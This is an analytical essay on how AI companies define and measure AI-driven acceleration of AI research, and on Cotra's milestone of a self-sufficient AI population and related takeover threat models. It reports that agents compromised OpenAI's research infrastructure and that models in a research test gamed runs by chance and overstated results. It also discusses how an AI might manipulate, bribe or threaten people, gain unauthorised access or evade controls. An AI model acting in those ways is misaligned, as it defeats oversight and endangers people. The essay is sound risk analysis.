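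Suppose AI speeds up research on algorithms but does not affect the supply of chips. If computing power still triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient for the combined gain to reach 81. That is three years' worth of normal improvement in one year, so research on algorithms has to go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast.

If the company can't get any new chips that year, the same 27-fold improvement in algorithms gives a combined gain of only 27-fold, or a year and a half of normal progress. The model has sped up research on algorithms just as much as before, but it no longer meets the condition.

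Anthropic revised its wording in July partly to settle cases like this. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest extended period it has seen without such help. In the year without new chips, Anthropic would have expected a threefold gain without AI, so a 27-fold gain passes the first comparison. It fails the second because earlier years had ninefold gains, and twice that pace would be an 81-fold gain. Anthropic uses the second comparison because the existing trend may just continue if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up.

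That is a reasonable way to predict what will happen next if the chip shortage continues. It is less reassuring if the shortage could end, because a company that narrowly missed the threshold for lack of chips could cross it soon after a large delivery.

Anthropic has clarified this condition twice since introducing it in February 2026. The first version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In the July changelog, Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

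### What the companies measured in 2026

The most detailed public figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. AI agents were working 3.1 hours for every hour of human work. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than people.

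These figures measure OpenAI's use of AI and give only an upper limit on how much AI helps. If each agent-day were worth a human day, OpenAI would have about 4.1 times as much research labour as its staff alone provide. That would not produce a fivefold speed-up even if p were 1. With p at 0.5, research would be about 1.6 times as fast.

Most agent-days are probably worth less than a human day. OpenAI found that agents succeeded more often in July than in January at most levels of difficulty, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning.

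Some of OpenAI's measures come closer to measuring an effect on research. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although the supply of chips had also grown significantly. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding help sessions because few people came. Both changes suggest that agents have reduced a real but fairly small source of delay.

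The Decoder describes a more ambitious example, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, given a fairly vague instruction, carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna. It also reports that tokens produced per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6, but this again measures use.

OpenAI concluded that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but gave no overall figure for the speedup. It expects progress to speed up less than these measures suggest. It judged that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

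The same figures show how much a company's own safety rules affect the speed of its research. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training, restored it with new restrictions and paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In August, it added further restrictions after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The number of chips assigned to Astra-class experiments fell by 59 percent in the following week, but researchers moved most of that capacity to other models. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring also increases the computing power required by about 20 percent.

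Such rules could change the result of an impact test. If a model made progress five times as fast for two months and the company then imposed controls that cut this to three times, the fivefold speedup would not last the "several months" that the lagging indicator requires. That could be the right result while the controls stayed in place, because the dangerous acceleration would have stopped. But lifting the controls could restore it, so the company would still need to treat the model as having nearly met the threshold.

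Anthropic has found the threshold hard to judge by any method. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already decided to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The Decoder reports that in June Anthropic stressed that full recursive self-improvement had not happened but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

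According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its research levels as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30 percent chance that a crossing will be reported by late 2027.

### Whether AI can do a whole research project

Outside researchers can't see how fast a company's research is going, but they can test whether a model could do the work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training method. Epoch compared their results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen that paper and had no internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments.

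Neither model came close. Under generous scoring, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15 percent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Sol also seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reports overstated the results.

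Epoch AI also tried newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which still fell short of the paper's results even though they had probably seen it in training. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the paper describes an idea that worked and most human ideas don't. A team of good researchers with the same chips and no knowledge of the paper might also have failed. The comparison also covers only one project. But the result is strong evidence that these models are not superhuman researchers and could not replace a company's whole research staff.

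It is weaker evidence about acceleration, since a model can speed up research a lot without being able to run a project alone. The misleading reports do reduce acceleration, because people have to check the work. At the first company above, ten days of checking would lengthen a project from 20 days to 30 and cut the speed-up from 5 times to 3.3 times.

Another test gave a similar result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, presents two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to tackle the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

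AI does much better when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, out of a model. The agents could score each attempt on public tests. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and starting from the researchers' ideas didn't help the agents.

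Eight hours is a short time for a person to develop a training method, so the result doesn't show that the agents are better researchers in general. But together, the three studies suggest that s is already large for work with a clear score and small for choosing and developing an original idea. A company's p may depend partly on how much of its research it can turn into problems with a clear score.

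### The case for measuring acceleration

The best argument for the impact conditions is that the companies fear acceleration itself. If a model could do every researcher's job but the company had no spare chips for experiments, capabilities might advance no faster than before, and oversight could keep up. A threshold based only on ability would still require the same precautions as if progress had sped up sharply.

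The opposite mistake, missing a real acceleration, is more dangerous. At the company with p = 0.9, researchers still do a tenth of the original work, so the model can't replace them. Although research is five times as fast, the model might fail a strict capability test. An impact condition would be met, even if the acceleration came from many modest tools that no evaluator had thought to test together.

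A company can also measure its own research more easily than an economist can measure AI's effect on the world economy. Most of what it needs to measure happens inside the company, and it knows how many chips and researchers it has and when it finished each model.

But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that both of OpenAI's Critical indicators come too late, when acceleration may already be dangerous. The leading indicator requires a model that is already better at AI research than the best people, and the lagging one requires several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. After three months at that speed, a company would have made fifteen months of progress by 2024 standards before it had to halt development. The post also objects that OpenAI defines neither a "generational" improvement nor "several months", so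 people could disagree about whether the indicator had been met.

The post proposes a capability trigger in place of both. OpenAI would stop when METR's "time horizon" for a model passed two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This trigger would give earlier warning and the same result at every company. But such tests need tasks that a computer or an expert can score reliably, and AI already does best on those. A model might pass two months on software projects while still failing at research like Epoch AI's.

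Anthropic's wording reduces the delay differently, by counting acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed. But an expectation is easier to dispute, especially when acting on it would be expensive.

### When the model moves to another company

The main objection to the impact conditions is that one company's result may not hold elsewhere. Suppose the second company above correctly measures a 1.8-fold speed-up, so its model passes neither a doubling test nor a fivefold one. The model can't replace all the company's researchers, so it passes no capability test either, and the company keeps its ordinary security. If someone steals the model's weights and runs them in a laboratory like the first company's, research there becomes five times as fast.

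Having alternative conditions, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, doesn't solve this problem. A model may not be good enough to meet the capability condition, and its owner may not have enough chips to meet the impact condition, but the model could still be dangerous if someone else used it.

Google DeepMind recommends different security against theft for each of its levels. At the acceleration level, it advises against the most expensive security because it expects acceleration to come from models built into a company's working methods, "rather than the model alone", so a thief who took only the weights would gain less. At the automation level, it recommends stronger protection because anyone with enough computing power could use such a model to develop much more powerful ones quickly. It adds that the whole field has to adopt this security.

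The first half of this reasoning depends on how hard it is to rebuild the working methods. A thief who stole a model that is excellent at programming could ask it to write much of the missing software. The thief would still need chips, and few groups outside the leading companies and some governments have enough of them. The danger is greatest if the thief is a well-resourced state, or if a company releases the weights publicly and a richer rival gets them.

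A company could deal with much of this by estimating the speed-up under more favourable conditions than its own. It could measure how much the model shortens each kind of research task, then calculate the overall speed-up for a laboratory with short queues and plenty of chips. The second company would report a speed-up of 1.8 times in its own research and about 5 times in the best-equipped laboratory that could plausibly obtain the model. It could use the first figure to decide how closely to monitor its own research, and the second to decide how well to guard the model's weights.

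## Robots and power inside the milestone: Cotra's self-sufficient AI population

The AI companies' research thresholds depend mostly on conditions inside one company. Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 defined transformative AI by a growth rate, has since proposed a milestone that also depends on mines, factories and power stations. In a January 2026 post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she called it a "completely self-sufficient AI population". It consists of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The world reaches this milestone when the AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

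Cotra was responding to an argument about whether Claude Opus 4.5 already counted as AGI. She thinks "AGI" has become too vague to be worth arguing about, and that phrases like "cognitive tasks" let people agree on a definition while picturing very different things. Many people who would say that AGI already exists would find the idea that AI might soon outlive humanity absurd.

### What the AI systems would have to do

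To keep running, the AI population would first need robots to repair, and eventually replace, its power supply, its chips and the buildings that house them.

The AI systems would also have to increase in number. They might begin by training smaller versions of themselves or making their code more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would need more hardware. That might mean mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching chips onto the wafers with lithography machines, and building more data centres and power stations.

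Over longer periods, the AIs would have to replace materials that ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science and technology far beyond what people have now. She uses "indefinitely" to mean until growth approaches hard physical limits.

Nobody can run the full test, and Cotra expects a period when the answer is unclear because people still do a few jobs and it isn't obvious how hard those people would be to replace. A company could run a partial test by leaving a mine, a chip factory and a power station to AI and robots for a year and counting how often a person had to step in.

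### Why Cotra wants deployment in the definition

Suppose the same AI model exists in two worlds. In the first, it already runs robots that maintain the power grid and make chips. In the second, it could do this work, but people still do it. Only the first world has reached the milestone, because if all humans died, the AI copies there would carry on, while those in the second might lose power before they could build the robots they needed.

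Cotra calls this dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as AI can handle every part of its own production. Someone who expects them to wait for decades has an important disagreement with her, which a good forecasting target should reveal.

The definition depends on the AI's capability as well as on deployment. Cotra allows that the AI in the second world might find a creative way to survive, such as using its few robots to build more. A more capable AI needs less set up in advance, so no fixed number of robots marks the threshold.

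In January 2026 Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Her forecast relies on her doubt that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. The industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and AI companies could take over slower parts of the supply chain. If the last abilities take several more years to arrive, earlier AI systems may have automated much of the work by then, which would make the newest systems quick to add.

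### Whether the delay would be only a couple of years

Cotra debated this forecast with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, in Asterisk magazine's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even when it works. He visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots were delivering lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots were still far from everywhere, even though they had needed no major hardware breakthrough. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable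 robots.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) provides figures for testing both views. In its scenario, robots become able to do most manual work and demand surges at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current supply is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. The paper still estimates that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

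If output grew smoothly to 3 million a year, factories would build about 1.1 million humanoids in the first two years after the surge. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. Even if each robot did the work of two people, they would replace only about 2.2 million of those workers. If output kept doubling every year after 2030, the total built would pass 100 million about seven and a half years after the surge, which is sooner than Lee expects but much later than a couple of years.

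These figures may be too pessimistic for Cotra's scenario. Denain and Rivière assume that people manage the expansion, and they leave out robots that help build more robots. Specialised machines could also do much of the work. Once humans were gone, the AI systems would need only the industries that kept them running, and wouldn't have to produce food, clothes or phones.

Durability could matter as much as the number of robots produced. In the long run, the number of working robots equals the number made each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. At 3 million a year, robots that last three years would form a workforce of 9 million. If each one wore out after a week, only about 58,000 would be working at any time. Lee doubts that robots will soon match the human body, which can work for decades and heal its own minor injuries.

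He also expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs with cheap specialised machines and hire people for the rest. That would make commercial sense, but it would leave a few essential workers spread across the world. For example, a copper mine in Chile might still need one person on site to clear jams. This automation could raise productivity enormously without producing a self-sufficient AI population.

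A self-sufficient AI population would also need knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on many of these jobs by then, because chip production is a bottleneck and expanding it would be very profitable. She also expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar work by trial and error. Lee agrees that more chip factories would be profitable but isn't sure that replacing the workers with AI would make the factories run much faster.

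The AI systems might have some time to learn. A post by the research group AI Impacts puts the life of an AI chip at about five to seven years. If chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, half would still work after three years. If the software became twice as efficient over that time, the same number of AI copies could keep running. But the chips need electricity, so the AI systems would have to be able to maintain a power supply almost immediately.

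Cotra's estimate of a couple of years seems reasonable for AI research and chip design, where companies already want to automate and most of the work happens on computers. It seems too short for the whole supply chain, unless ordinary automation has replaced most of the workers before AI gains the last abilities it needs. Power stations and mines are more heavily regulated than AI laboratories, and AI companies would find it much harder to take over every supplier than to build their own generators.

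A later post in Planned Obsolescence describes more clearly the sequence Cotra expects. AI first becomes "adequate" at a kind of work when it can make some progress without people, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed it up. Cotra expects AI to pass all three points in AI research before it becomes adequate at AI production, which covers everything from power plants to chip factories. After that, she thinks, what remains would mainly be putting AI in enough places and building enough robots.

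AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra thinks AI far more intelligent than people might develop tiny self-replicating machines, partly based on biology, and skip much of today's industry. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. If it happened quickly, counting robot factories would give little warning.

### How many people AI still needs

Researchers could try to track progress toward Cotra's milestone by estimating the smallest number of living people needed to keep the AI population going. The milestone is reached when that number is zero, and Cotra guesses that it is in the tens of millions today.

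H depends on both the AI and the world. A better model might direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces, so that a chip factory no longer needed specialists. Better robots would lower H even if the model stayed the same. Lee thinks AI could run a society with people doing the physical work a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse. He thinks it would take far more than a few thousand people, perhaps tens of millions.

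Cotra cares about the exact number because it affects how a takeover could work. An AI that needed ten million workers would need the cooperation of much of a country, while one that needed only 1,000 might bribe, threaten or persuade enough people in secret. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain and record which jobs people still do, so that the growing danger would be visible years before H reached zero.

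### Which threats need robots and power

Cotra is interested in the milestone because misaligned AI systems might kill everyone. An AI that did this while it still needed people would destroy itself too. AI Impacts makes the same argument and considers whether the AI could first test all the skills it would need. It could, but people would notice an AI practising chip manufacturing much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

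This argument assumes that the AI wants to survive. AI Impacts acknowledges that some humans commit murder-suicide, and an AI might do something similar. But research at RAND suggests that even an AI that didn't care about surviving might have to keep running for some time without human help. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes how his team looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would therefore have to find and kill the survivors after society had collapsed.

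Vermeer's team concluded that the AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without people. The Sociable reports that the physical work would take either human help or generally capable robots. One of the team's scenarios may need less follow-up, because a few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable and would stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. But producing that much would take a large chemical industry, which people now run.

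AI could take control long before it could do without people. Cotra thinks AI systems might hold power over the world while relying on humans for important physical tasks, as human rulers do. A comment on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI in this position would have no reason to hurry and could have people build the robots that would later replace them. This threat can exist even when H is in the millions, if enough of those people obey.

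*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of such threats on where people deploy an AI, what it could use to affect the world, and what it is allowed to do. An AI that manages military communications could be dangerous without any robots, while a more capable AI might do little harm if it could only answer questions about recipes.

Runaway AI research needs even less from the outside world. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI companies, governments and the military are the adopters that matter most. The companies could start recursive self-improvement before most other firms had changed how they work. They would need plenty of chips and electricity for experiments, but they would not need hospitals or factories to adopt AI.

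A human attacker might need only a little help from AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that even AI with little autonomy can cause severe harm when misused, because a person supplies the intention and can carry out the physical steps. They also describe a much slower threat, in which people hand over important decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. Unlike the others, this threat depends on wide adoption.

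| Threat | Robots? | Energy? | Legal permission? | Wide adoption? | Published account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills all humans and survives | Yes, or another technology that replaces human hands | Yes, from a supply that AI can maintain | No | Not across the economy, but AI must be able to run its own supply chain | AI Impacts; Scientific American |
| AI takes control but still relies on human workers | No | Yes, but people can maintain the supply | No, if it can gain access by other means | No, but it needs access to important institutions | Planned Obsolescence; Stix and colleagues |
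| Research runs away inside a company | No | Yes, enough for the company's copies and experiments | Very little under current law | No | AI Futures Project |
| AI helps a human attacker | No, a person can do the physical work | Very little | No | No | Sienicki and Sienicki |
| People gradually lose their influence to AI | No | Yes, enough for mass use | Usually | Yes | Sienicki and Sienicki |

The answers are judgements based on these accounts. In the column on legal permission, the law matters because it affects what an AI that is trying to kill everyone has to work with, such as how many robots exist and whether AI already runs the power grid, even though a lack of permission wouldn't stop that AI.

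Robots and power stations belong in the milestone for the first threat because an AI that killed everyone would stop running without them. The same milestone would be wrong for the other threats, because a government that waited for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions might already have lost control and would have done nothing about misuse. Cotra warns against waiting that long.

### What a threat model inherits from the milestone

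A threat model that starts from a self-sufficient AI population depends on every assumption behind the date of that milestone. Suppose two researchers agree that AI will have the necessary abilities in 2032 and disagree only about how long the mines, factories and robots will take to build. If one expects two more years and the other expects 15, the first will date the start of the threat to 2034 and the second to 2047.

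The later date could be right for this particular threat and still mislead people about how long they have to prepare. If the AI took control in 2033 using human workers, it would have the remaining 14 years to build robots. People would need to have precautions against extinction in place before 2033, even though the AI could not yet cause extinction without destroying itself.

The milestone can also help people choose precautions. Cotra recommends asking how a misaligned AI would eventually become self-sufficient. If a current model tried to take over, it would probably try to depend less on people, and investigators could look for signs of this that a test of the model's abilities alone would miss. For example, they might check who is ordering large numbers of robots, or why a data centre is building a power supply that needs no staff.

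### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan would object to treating any level of capability as the point at which people lose control. In AI Snake Oil, they argue that discussions of catastrophic risk often confuse an AI's capability with its power, which depends on the environment people design for it.

Their example is the definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei first lists things the AI could do, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. He then adds that it can act on the internet, order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people. These additions describe power that people could withhold rather than capability, since a company could give the same model a laboratory and a budget or only a text box.

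Kapoor and Narayanan think people can keep AI as a tool however capable it becomes. They expect businesses to have strong reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, and want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary. On this view, whether AI reaches Cotra's milestone depends partly on what people choose. If people always kept control of enough power stations, AI would never become self-sufficient, although it would be hard to know how many were enough.

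The main reply is that a capable system might gain power that nobody meant to give it. Stix and colleagues worry about a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems either have enough access to cause a loss of control or could acquire it themselves. They warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. For example, an AI that is allowed to read a company's accounts but not to make payments still has some power over the money if it can persuade a manager that a bill needs paying urgently.

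In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents compromised its research infrastructure, which suggests that this worry is realistic. The incident also gives some support to Kapoor and Narayanan, because the company found the problem and tightened its restrictions. It remains uncertain whether detection and tighter restrictions would work against a much more capable system that was trying to avoid discovery.

The AI Futures Project thinks outside controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, partly because they give people time to find better methods, but would not be enough against superintelligence. It compares relying on them at that point to relying on ordinary website security against a determined national intelligence agency. Passwords and filters stop most criminals, but an agency with enough resources can bribe an employee or tamper with the equipment. The AI Futures Project therefore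 wants AI systems that have no motive to attack.

It also doubts that cautious institutions will decide how much power AI gets. Kapoor and Narayanan have pointed out that hospitals were slow to adopt complex AI for predicting illness. But the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their hospitals. Asking a chatbot for advice gives it much less power than connecting it to a ventilator, but most people in an institution can be taking AI's advice even if the institution refuses to adopt it.

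Withholding access reduces what an AI can do, so capability alone is not enough for a takeover. But an AI could gain access beyond what people initially grant it, through persuasion, theft or hacking. More capable systems could gain more this way, which makes their official permissions a less reliable guide to their power. A threat model should therefore include the access an AI could obtain as well as the access it has been given.

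### A takeover without an economic warning

This distinction matters in the extreme case from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, in which regulation keeps AI out of the economy until a misaligned system takes power by force. Just before the takeover, the world would not have passed Cotra's growth test. It would probably have no self-sufficient AI population either, because the same laws would have kept robots out of factories and power stations. After the takeover, the AI would at first have to rely on human workers. Of the milestones so far, only those based on capability or on research inside the companies could have served as a warning.

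Davidson describes economic measures as lagging indicators, because dangerous capabilities may exist long before any economic effects. Some forecasters hope the economy will give a gradual warning. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, so people would see AI change the economy for several years before the fastest growth began. In Davidson's case, they would lose control before either doubling.

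Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that laws strict enough to stop almost all economic use would also deprive the AI of most of the means to take over, such as access to banks, factories and the electricity grid. That makes a takeover under such laws less likely, but it could still happen if the law kept AI out of ordinary firms while exempting the military, or if a company did its own research with a model it was not allowed to sell. The danger would then remain, but the rules would hide it from economists.

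### Two forecasters who both say 20 percent

Suppose Ana and Ben each put the chance of a self-sufficient AI population by 2036 at 20 percent. Ana thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI will have the necessary abilities by then, but only a 25 percent chance that, if it does, the robots, power and factories will also be in place. Ben thinks there is only a 25 percent chance that AI will have the abilities, but an 80 percent chance that, if it does, the robots, power and factories will be in place too.

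| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AI has the abilities | 80% | 25% |
| Outside conditions are in place, given the abilities | 25% | 80% |
| Forecast for the milestone | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast if a test shows that AI has the abilities | 25% | 80% |
| Forecast if the outside conditions become certain | 80% | 25% |

Ana and Ben both forecast 20 percent, but they disagree greatly about AI. If a new model turned out to have all the necessary abilities, Ana's forecast would barely change, while Ben's would rise to 80 percent. They would also disagree about threats that need those abilities but no robots, such as an AI that takes control with the help of human workers. Ana's probability that an AI with the necessary abilities exists would be more than three times Ben's.

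Ana and Ben should also want different policies. Cutting the chance of the abilities by ten percentage points would lower Ben's forecast from 20 to 12 percent, but Ana's only to 17.5 percent. Keeping AI out of power stations and chip factories might instead cut the chance of the outside conditions by ten points, which would lower Ana's forecast to 12 percent and Ben's to 17.5 percent. Ana also has more reason to fund alignment research and security now, because she thinks very capable systems will probably exist whether or not they have robots.

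These calculations work because the second probability is conditional on AI having the abilities. Forecasters often estimate the two probabilities separately and multiply them, which is correct only if the abilities and the outside conditions are independent. If Ana thought the abilities were 80 percent likely and the outside conditions were 25 percent likely overall, the chance of both could be anywhere from 5 to 25 percent. The same range applies to Ben.

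Progress in AI is probably connected to progress in robotics, energy, regulation and adoption. A very capable AI could help to design robots and run factories, and the AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. A boom in AI investment could pay for both better models and more power stations. But AI progress could also slow adoption if a frightening new model led governments to ban AI from critical industries. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating causes as independent and against multiplying the same list of factors for every kind of catastrophe. For example, a low chance of enough robots should reduce a forecast of extinction by self-sufficient AI but should have almost no effect on a forecast of AI-assisted terrorism.

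The debate between Cotra and Lee shows why it helps to publish both numbers. Cotra recalled Lee saying he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years. He mainly doubted that it would have enough suitable robot bodies. Someone who saw only his forecast of less than 10 percent in 20 years could easily mistake him for a sceptic about AI.
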